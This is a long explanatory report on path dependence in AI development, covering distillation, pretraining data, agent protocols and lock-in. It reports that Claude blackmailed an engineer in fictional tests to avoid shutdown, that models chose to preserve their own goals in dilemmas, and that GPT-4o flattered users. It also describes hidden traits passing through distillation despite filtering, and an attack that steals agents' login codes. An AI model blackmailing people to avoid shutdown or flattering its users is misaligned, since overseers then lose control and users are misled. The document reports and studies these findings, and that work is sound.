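Distillation can transmit traits that nobody can see in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "teacher" model could pass a preference to a "student" through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. For instance, they told the teacher that it loved owls, asked it to continue a series of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers, starting from the same base model but without the instruction about owls. The student often chose owls when asked for its favourite animal.

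In later replications, the effect depended heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. When they updated all of the student's parameters, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When they used the smallest version of LoRA, a common method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

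Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile by-product of this shortcut. They also found that the effect depends on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. Its rate before training was 9%.

Feng and colleagues dispute that LoRA is the cause. They found that students could acquire the preference without it, but needed far more data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced the effect without LoRA, in a small model. LoRA therefore seems to strengthen subliminal learning but isn't necessary for it. Separately, the dependence on opening instructions may limit how often a hidden preference shows up in use.

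Tang and colleagues also studied how numbers can carry a preference. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The random sequences produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small open models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, another family. Part of the signal therefore comes from a model with a certain preference using some numbers slightly more often, and the rest presumably comes from the order of the numbers.

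Cloud and colleagues believed that the teacher and student had to share a starting model. Tang and colleagues tested this by training many pairs that were related to different degrees. They counted how often the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student that had learned from an unbiased teacher:

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
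|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point makes the effect much stronger, though it is evidently not essential. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from a larger OLMo model to a Qwen model.

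The difference largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. Preferences then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the teacher can give animal names a higher probability even where no animal appears in the text. In a related test, removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced the effect.

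These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, with some on trees and colours, so they provide little evidence of how readily a dangerous habit would spread. They do suggest that a company that trains each new model on the outputs of a close relative could pass an unnoticed trait through several products. A new rival model that starts from different parameters and learns only from text would probably inherit less of it. This kind of transmission may therefore preserve flaws within the established design, but it gives that design no obvious advantage over a rival.

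### What models learn from reading about AI

A model can also pick up habits from text that is openly about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. They removed most of that material for one model. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

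The team then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it follow its developers' goals or preserve its own. The models chose the misaligned action, the one that conflicts with what people want from the system, at the following rates:

| Material about AI | Dilemmas covered by the added documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
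| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good conduct | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most because the team wrote no documents about those dilemmas. Good examples still helped there, while bad examples made no difference. However, choosing between two written options is a limited test, because a model may pick the right answer but not act on it when it has tools and a task to finish.

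The benefit lasted through later training. All four models went through the same process to make them helpful and safe. When they were then tested with an instruction to behave well, the model whose early training included text about good conduct chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model whose early training included text about bad conduct now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so early harmful examples did not cause lasting damage in this case.

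Anthropic found something similar in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examine why Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They suspect that its safety training had not covered such situations, so it relied on what it had learned about AI from the web, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

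They therefore trained models on new documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AIs that act well. Models had written both, and the stories were not about blackmail. In the best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good responses. This resembles facilitation, since earlier models wrote training data that improved later ones.

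What a model learns from training examples seems to matter more than how closely they match the test. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 cases in which an AI declined to misbehave in a dilemma similar to the test's. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the best of the closely matched data and used one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved behaviour in a broader audit.

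Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations that their tests miss, and they have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

Some of their results also suggest limits. Training on cases close to the test improved the test score but not results on the broader audit. Even after training on the constitution, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The results are good evidence that well-chosen text can improve conduct in situations it never mentions, but weaker evidence that developers can rely on this, since the main tests covered three kinds of fictional misconduct and one company's models.

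Better training data could make general agents safer, which would reduce the harm if they shut out a safer design. But it could also give buyers less reason to look for an alternative.

### Undoing the changes

Developers can filter out AI text, but only imperfectly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI has written or edited 32.8% of pages in English, or 328 of every 1,000. A detector that catches 72% of those pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human ones would remove 236 AI pages and 30 human pages. About 12.5% of the remaining pages would still be written or edited by AI. In languages where the detector catches only 36% of AI pages, filtering would be much less effective.

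Hidden traits are harder to filter because nobody knows what to look for. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a preference for the United Kingdom answered ordinary questions. An AI judge, told what the preference was, removed every answer that showed even a subtle sign of it, yet student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. People and other AI judges could later find traces of the preference in many of those answers, so better filters might help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detects and blocks a trait without needing to know it in advance, but reports tests on only one model.

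Feng and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving too far from its original parameters made subliminal learning stronger. Developers sometimes use such penalties as a precaution against unwanted changes.

Dated archives are a cleaner source of training data. Visokay and colleagues ran a more accurate commercial detector on 20,100 pages from scans made before 2022, and it flagged only two. Common Crawl has published its scans since 2008, so a newcomer can use the same old pages as an established company. The nectar experiments were very different, because late yeast could not use the nectar as it was before the bacteria arrived. But a model trained only on old pages would lack information about recent events, discoveries and software.

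New human writing could fill the gap, and government and university sites still contain little AI text. But proving that a person wrote something is becoming harder. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story after a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the organizers have not reached a conclusion. A developer who pays for human writing would have the same difficulty verifying many thousands of texts.

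Retraining from scratch removes what the old parameters contained. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train each of their models, and the leading companies' models need far more. A full restart may be unnecessary, though, because most of the benefit of good examples of AI behavior remained when the team added them only in the last tenth of the initial training. Adding them also worked better than removing text about AI, which meant discarding about 9% of the data.

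Restarting training helps only if the new data are free of the problem. If a developer uses the old model to write the data, the new model may pick up the old model's traits, especially if both start from the same initial parameters.

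## Agent protocols, tools and user habits

A developer who retrains a model from scratch on clean data still has to connect it to the software that customers use. These connections matter most for AI agents, which NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* defines as systems that can make decisions and act on complex goals with limited human supervision. (NCCoE is a US government cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the current administration's term for AI.)

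Suppose the owner of a café asks an agent to replace a broken coffee grinder for less than $600. The agent relies on six layers:

| Layer | Its job in this example | Common standard in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Plans the steps | None, since competing companies supply models |
| Tool connection | Finds the old grinder's invoice in the accounting program | Model Context Protocol |
| Permissions | Let the agent read invoices but not change them | OAuth, an older web standard for granting limited access |
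| Identity | Shows which agent is asking, and for whom | Still in draft |
| Other agents | Agree a delivery date with the shop's agent | Agent2Agent |
| Payment | Proves that the owner approved the price | Agent Payments Protocol, which extends Agent2Agent |

Ideally, the owner could later switch to a different model without changing the other five layers. Whether this is possible depends largely on the protocols, the shared rules for how programs exchange messages.

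### Two protocols and who governs them

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Under MCP, the maker of an accounting program, for example, writes a small piece of software called a server that lists what an agent can do with the program and what information each action requires. An AI application passes the list to its model. When the model picks an action, the application sends the request to the server in a standard format. Without a common protocol, connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate integrations. With MCP, it takes 110, one for each application and one for each tool.

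Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a protocol for messages between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and give that agent a task without a person arranging it.

Neither company now owns its protocol. In December 2025, the MCP project's blog announced that Anthropic was donating MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block made the new foundation's founding contributions (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined it in August 2026, a year after IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A.

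MCP is widely used. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which includes a tracker last updated in November 2026, counts about 656 million downloads of the two main software kits in 30 days and 64,935 servers in the official registry. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated systems may fetch the same kit each time they rebuild a program. Still, monthly downloads of one kit rose from 35 million in November 2025 to 296 million in October 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support the protocol, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that millions of people a day use the servers in Claude's own directory.

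A2A is harder to measure. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts the organizations that support it, not the messages that agents send. Still, some uses are concrete, such as Huawei's adoption of A2A as the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps.

Official standards bodies have mostly come later. Ecma International (2025) published five standards for communication between agents, and between agents and people, in December 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic standards, met in July 2026 to discuss forming a group on agent communication. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records a show of hands in which 154 people favoured forming the group and 51 opposed it, but only 38 supported the proposed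 scope and 124 opposed it. One participant asked why people who already used MCP and A2A would rebuild their systems on something new. While 137 people offered to write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the result.

In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises voluntary guidelines and research on agent identity. China published a seven-part series on connecting agents in June 2026. *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, argues that MCP and A2A do not fully meet the industry's needs. Official standards exist, but they have to compete with protocols that developers already use.

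### What a shared protocol keeps open

MCP works much like facilitation for a late design. Once developers add MCP support to a new model, it can use tools that others built for its rivals, so the developers don't have to persuade 100 toolmakers that the model will succeed.

The protocol could also make it easier to add an independent guardrail. Since July 2026, it has required requests sent over the internet to name their action in a header, so a company can sort them without reading their contents. The company could send payment requests to a checker like the one LawZero plans and let searches through. The checker would still have to read the contents of each payment request, and the company would have to route all its agents' traffic through one point.

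MCP also supports designs that wait for human approval. A server can respond to a request with a question for the user, such as whether to delete three files, and the application then repeats the request with the answer attached. Under the July 2026 version, the application doesn't have to keep a connection open while the person decides. Companies can still build services that never request approval, but then the barrier to a more cautious design is the service rather than the protocol.

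### Assumptions that outlast their setting

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally pictured a single AI application communicating with a server on the same computer. Such a server can largely trust whoever is calling it. Once servers moved onto the internet, they needed a way to check who was calling.

The maintainers have since added such checks, but according to the Model Context Protocol project's August 2026 roadmap, the checks still rely on a person approving access in a browser. Many agents now run in data centres while their users are away, or pass part of a task to other agents. The café's agent might ask a second agent to compare grinder prices. The second agent doesn't need to see the invoices, but MCP doesn't yet have a standard way to recognize it and give it narrower permissions. Developers often use copied keys and long-lived passwords instead. If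 both agents use the same key and one of them misbehaves, the accounting program may be unable to distinguish them, and the owner may have to cut off both.

MCP's maintainers have made agent identity a priority. They plan to release the next version of the protocol in March 2027, more than two years after its launch. An IETF working group has adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, but it is not yet a standard.

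The Chinese series starts with agent identity. A registration service gives each agent its own code, which it can later suspend or revoke, and two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a briefing for European companies, reports that the documents are guidance for now, but China's standards agency plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. The trials should show whether strict identity rules are practical this early. They might also entrench a different assumption, that agents are long-lived, because a code for each agent suits a lasting assistant better than a system that creates thousands of temporary helpers. Whoever controls registration can also keep newcomers out.

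MCP's history is the best evidence that early assumptions can still change. The July 2026 version removed the opening exchange and the session that earlier connections relied on. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this as the largest revision since launch and warns that it will break existing software. Developers who had built on an experimental feature for long-running tasks had to move to a new one.

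The maintainers do not intend to make such breaks often. They now require at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature. This protects people who have built on the protocol, but it would also slow the removal of a feature that turned out to be unsafe.

One of the first features being phased out is "sampling", which lets a tool use whichever model the user has chosen. The suggested replacement is a direct connection from the toolmaker to a model company. This could tie the tool to that company, so a change to the shared protocol can make models harder to replace as well as easier. The practical loss is probably small, because few major applications supported sampling.

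### A safety check that is cheap early and costly late

When a user connects an agent to an online service, a login page opens. Once the user approves the connection, the login service returns a one-time code, which the agent's application exchanges for an access key. An application that deals with many login services can confuse them. An attacker who runs one of these services may trick the application into treating a code from a café's accounting service as a code from the attacker's service. The application then sends the code to the attacker, who may be able to use it to open the café's accounts.

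The remedy is for each login service to label its reply with its own name, which the application compares with the service it meant to use. If the application expects a reply from the attacker's service but the label names the accounting service, it stops. The MCP project describes the check as requiring little work. The internet standard for it dates from 2022, so MCP's designers could have required the label when they added login rules in March 2025, while developers were writing their login code anyway.

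They added the requirement in July 2026 instead, when many login services were already running without it. Applications now have to check the label if a reply has one, but they will be expected to reject replies without one only in a future version.

An example with invented numbers shows why the delay is harmful. An application works with 100 login services, and 60 of them send the label. If the application rejects unlabelled replies, its users lose access to 40 services. If it accepts them, an attacker can still misuse codes from those 40. Users may leave a strict application for a lenient one, and as long as most applications are lenient, the 40 operators have little reason to update. Once 99 services send the label, a strict application loses only one. This is the same kind of positive frequency dependence as in the competition models, because rejecting unlabelled replies becomes worthwhile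 only after enough services have adopted the label. Setting a common deadline for adoption is one way to get past that threshold.

The check takes no more code than it would have in 2025. The extra difficulty is in getting independent operators to change systems that already work.

Later security rules have not reached every server. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet and confirmed 7,973 running MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (about 41%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company that had meant to keep the server internal.

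The team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The most common flaws involved a system that lets unfamiliar applications register automatically, which the July 2026 version has begun to phase out. These were the servers the team could test fully, so they may not represent the rest.

MCP's first version did not require authentication for remote servers, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rapid changes since then may help explain the uneven security. But careless developers might have ignored the requirement even if it had existed from the start in 2024. Comparing servers built before and after each rule took effect would better show whether the delay weakened security.

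### How often customers switch

A shared protocol removes only some of the work of changing models, because a company may also have tailored its instructions, tests and stored notes to one model's behaviour. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* calls this dependence "software production lock-in", as distinct from dependence on a finished program or a data centre. The idea is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much a switch costs.

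Surveys suggest that using several models is common. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2025) reported that 37% of the technology executives it surveyed used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some also said that agents had made switching models harder, because changing one step of a long task can disrupt the others.

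Replacing a supplier is less common. In *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Even so, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Switching at 11% a year could hardly halve a supplier's share in 18 months, so much of the change probably came from new customers and new projects. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its market-share figures call for some caution.

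Early users can be loyal even where switching is technically easy. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied its usage records and found that some models had a group of early users who stayed far longer than later users. They suggest that the first model to solve a particular problem well tends to keep the people who had that problem. That would be a priority effect among products, but early users may also have stayed because they differed from later ones, for instance by having steadier work for the model.

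None of this measures whether a new design can enter the market. A company that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic has changed suppliers, but both sell general-purpose agents. Companies might find it easy to switch between such agents but hard to replace them with a system that only predicts or a set of narrow services.

### What falling prices show

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

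At this rate of price decline, a company that spends $10,000 a month on an old model whose price hasn't changed could, after a year, get the same benchmark performance for about $770 a month. If switching to the new model costs $50,000, the company recovers the money in less than six months. A company that spends only $100 a month would need about 45 years, so the same fall in price can lead heavy users to switch while light users stay with the old model.

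The heavy user may still not choose a new supplier. If its present supplier also offers a cheaper model, moving to that one probably takes less work. The estimate also concerns benchmark scores, so a company has to test whether a cheaper model does its own tasks as well. Falling prices give customers frequent reasons to reconsider, and so give late designs chances to enter, but those designs have to become cheaper too.

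### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some users stay with a model because they like it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected. Some had built their work routines around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend and found GPT-5 cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

GPT-4o tended to flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI had tried to make GPT-5 safer by reducing this tendency. Some of the people who wanted GPT-4o back may therefore have been missing that trait. If so, they were resisting an improvement within the same product, from the same company, at no extra charge.

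OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has several hundred million users, so 0.1% is several hundred thousand people. The figure probably understates how many people had been attached to the model, since free users had lost the option six months earlier and subscribers had to select it themselves.

The protest delayed the withdrawal by six months but did not prevent it, so this was a short alternative transient state. OpenAI could end it because GPT-4o ran on the company's computers. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, which anyone can download, its admirers could have kept running it for as long as they liked. Attachment could also favour a safer design if people got used to that design first.

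### When many agents share a flaw

Most agents depend on a small number of models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 77% of business use in Menlo's 2025 figures. Many agents also share the same connecting software. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counts 87 security warnings that MCP's official software projects published between January and mid-November 2026, 39 of them high or critical. A flaw in one of the main software kits can affect thousands of programs whose developers never individually chose that kit.

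Different companies' models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match only a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

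Shared flaws can make replacement easier or harder. A serious failure that hits many customers at once gives them all a reason to look elsewhere, much as a fire opens ground to new seedlings. But the supplier can fix every agent that uses a model by repairing that model, which removes the reason to leave. Customers who switch to another general-purpose agent may also find the same flaw there and conclude that nothing better is possible.

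Shared flaws also make a different design more valuable as a second opinion. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 10% of dangerous actions, and a company adds a second model to check it. If the second model also misses 10% of dangerous actions overall, but misses half of those the agent approves, 5% still get through. A less accurate checker that misses 20%, but whose errors are independent of the agent's, would let through only 2%. A rare design can therefore gain an advantage from being unlike the common one, which is the opposite of positive frequency dependence.

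This would let a safer design be used alongside the established agents, but only if its errors differ from theirs. Scientist AI would learn from much of the same text as today's models, so LawZero would have to compare its mistakes with theirs before promising customers an independent check.

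## Early AI systems that help build their successors

AI companies use their existing agents to write code for the next model, produce training text, run experiments and grade the results. An established AI design can therefore influence both the newcomer and its surroundings, whereas bacteria can sour the nectar that yeast will enter but do not help to create the yeast.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude also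 produced some of the ratings on which that figure is based.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* stated in September 2026 that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Very little of what its coding agents wrote was high-level planning. Incumbent systems therefore do much of the building and some of the testing, but make few of the main decisions.

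The closest ecological parallel is monopolization, in which a resident species adapts before its competitors arrive. An AI design can also improve while it has no serious rival, and it improves faster as its agents get better at research. But developers can use a general agent to build something quite unlike it, whereas a species adapts only through its own descendants. If LawZero used Claude to build Scientist AI, for example, the incumbent design would speed up its own replacement. Newcomers can pay to use an incumbent's agents, although companies often use their strongest models internally before selling access to them.

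### How research could follow the tools

A feedback loop might favour the established design. Current systems speed up some kinds of research more than others, so researchers do more of the work that has become easy. The next systems build on that work and are even better at it.

There is good evidence for the first step. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The goal and scoring are fixed in advance, which favors the models.

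Agents do less well when they have to decide what is worth doing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that they still find this kind of research challenging. Its authors call the finding tentative and acknowledge that they are known for taking a side in the debate about self-improving AI. In one Anthropic study, however, agents designed their own experiments on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open safety problem. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

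Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does well. This is a reason to expect rapid progress, but it also suggests that the established design will benefit most, since a new design has to work before anyone can scale it up.

The second and third steps lack comparable evidence. Researchers could test the second by giving some teams access to agents before others and comparing how many of each group's projects depart from standard methods.

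### What OpenAI's figures measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Kind of task | Completed unaided | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46%, up from 23% in March | October |
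| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35%, up from 13% in March | October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% | August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Such a change could raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters were monitoring, it would be 65.5%.

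The figures measure the acceleration of research, not its direction. A laboratory that only refined its existing design could report the same 46% as one that spent half its time on alternatives. OpenAI's estimate of where researchers directed their effort is a closer measure of direction. Contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI attributes this to new staff, transfers into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Research can therefore change direction for reasons unrelated to what agents do well. But the safety and alignment category does not separate work on making general agents safer from work on replacing them.

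Agents may also be starting to influence the direction of research. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticized the agents' research judgement.

Evidence from Anthropic also concerns speed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence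 that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Outsiders would have the same difficulty checking whether a company's research had narrowed.

### When cheap research helps a neglected design

Agents could also make neglected designs easier to explore. Suppose that two designs each need 100 research tasks, and each task takes a person four hours. When an agent completes a task, the person spends no time on it. With invented success rates, the human work would be:

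| Agents' success rate | Hours for the established design | Hours for the neglected design |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 400 | 400 |
| 60% on established, 30% on neglected | 160 | 280 |
| 80% on established, 40% on neglected | 80 | 240 |
| 95% on both | 20 | 20 |

In the second and third rows, the neglected design takes less work to study but falls further behind the established one. A company looking for the best return on its researchers' time would therefore favour the established design more than before, while a nonprofit already committed to the neglected design could do more with the same staff. If agents become equally good at working on both designs, as in the last row, they no longer give the established design an advantage.

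Agents can also reduce the labor needed to replace old software. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Saving this much labor could weaken lock-in that exists only because nobody has time to rewrite old programs. However, a new architecture often needs new code to run models efficiently, as the Olmo team's hybrid did. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks of that kind.

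Computing power is another limit. Even if agents can develop a hundred new ideas with little of it, someone has to give up chips to test them at scale. In August, OpenAI imposed security restrictions on its Astra model. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the company's other models took up about 85% of the computing power they lost. Similarly, when researchers removed one strain of the bee-gut bacteria, its relatives took part of the space. One week at one company is little evidence about AI research in general, but it shows why freed resources may not reach a different design.

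### Feedback through people's beliefs

An early AI system might also influence its successors through its users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users, and later learns from text those users write. In the paper's mathematical model, people and an AI system treat each other's beliefs as evidence. If they trust each other enough, the whole group can become increasingly certain of something false.

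A simplified example shows how counting the same evidence twice can do this. Someone makes one observation and forms an opinion. An AI system learns that opinion and repeats it, and the person mistakes the answer for independent confirmation, which doubles the weight of the original evidence. The person then makes a new observation, which adds a weight of 1. If w is the total weight of the evidence, each round changes it to

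2w + 1

After ten rounds, the person has made 11 observations but is as confident as if there had been 2,047. The first observation still accounts for half the total weight, whereas it would account for one-eleventh if each observation counted once. Early evidence therefore has a lasting advantage just because it came first.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the users, and analysed real conversations with ChatGPT. They found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of the real conversations after OpenAI released new versions of its GPT models. This fits their hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks. Less varied conversations also do not necessarily mean that people hold more false beliefs.

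The study does not test whether this loop favours one AI design. The loop could do so if researchers asked the established systems which designs were promising, and those systems repeated what most researchers already thought. But the loop depends on users trusting the AI, and a researcher who tests a suggestion adds evidence that did not come from the AI.

### Preserving goals for millions of years

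*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a much more extreme possibility. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

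They also use "lock-in" more broadly than economists do. In their sense, a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in when the range of likely outcomes shrinks greatly. Human extinction would count, although it has nothing to do with a technology's past adoption.

They argue that an institution could preserve an entire AI mind and consult it about new problems, whereas written constitutions leave later generations to guess what the founders would have thought. Digital copies can correct one another's errors. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep copies far apart so that one local disaster can't damage them all.

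The institution would also have to keep acting on the stored goals. People die, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders, and many governments have fallen because soldiers or officials stopped supporting them. AI systems could replace those people. A system that keeps learning might gradually change its values, so the institution could restart an original copy for important decisions, or ask many copies and follow the majority. If necessary, it could forbid the kinds of reasoning that might change its goals.

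Finally, nobody else could be strong enough to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume it has uncontested economic and military power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could watch potential rivals and stop them from building dangerous weapons. With backup copies and energy sources that do not need sunlight, it could also survive a disaster that darkened the sky for years.

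Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less certain that AI systems would keep the intended goals. Nobody has solved the problem of giving advanced AI reliable goals. If developers build such systems without solving it, Finnveden and colleagues expect that people might permanently lose power to AI instead.

Majority voting removes random changes in values, but copies of one model could all make the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the copies different information and letting them debate. That might expose some shared errors, but not one that every copy overlooks. Finnveden and colleagues' argument would also fail for institutions that allow free philosophical inquiry if all such inquiry eventually led to the same values, because their different starting goals would then converge.

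Finnveden and colleagues regard political coordination between powerful groups as a larger obstacle than cost. Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* on his blog, Cold Takes, he called this a weak point of his own case and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the missing detail, but the technology and concentration of power it describes do not exist.

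The argument gives a way for an early advantage in the competition between AI designs to last almost indefinitely, but it does not show that the first successful design would gain that advantage. The same methods could preserve good institutions as well as bad ones, and an institution could keep elections or moral debate as permanent ways of changing its goals.

### Does centralized AGI shut out its alternative?

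Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, goes further, arguing that if centralized AGI comes first, it will concentrate resources and power and prevent a later move to decentralized collective intelligence, in which many connected systems solve problems cooperatively. If decentralized collective intelligence comes first, Williams argues, cooperation will become the lasting pattern instead. Williams calls a switch in either direction "structurally infeasible".

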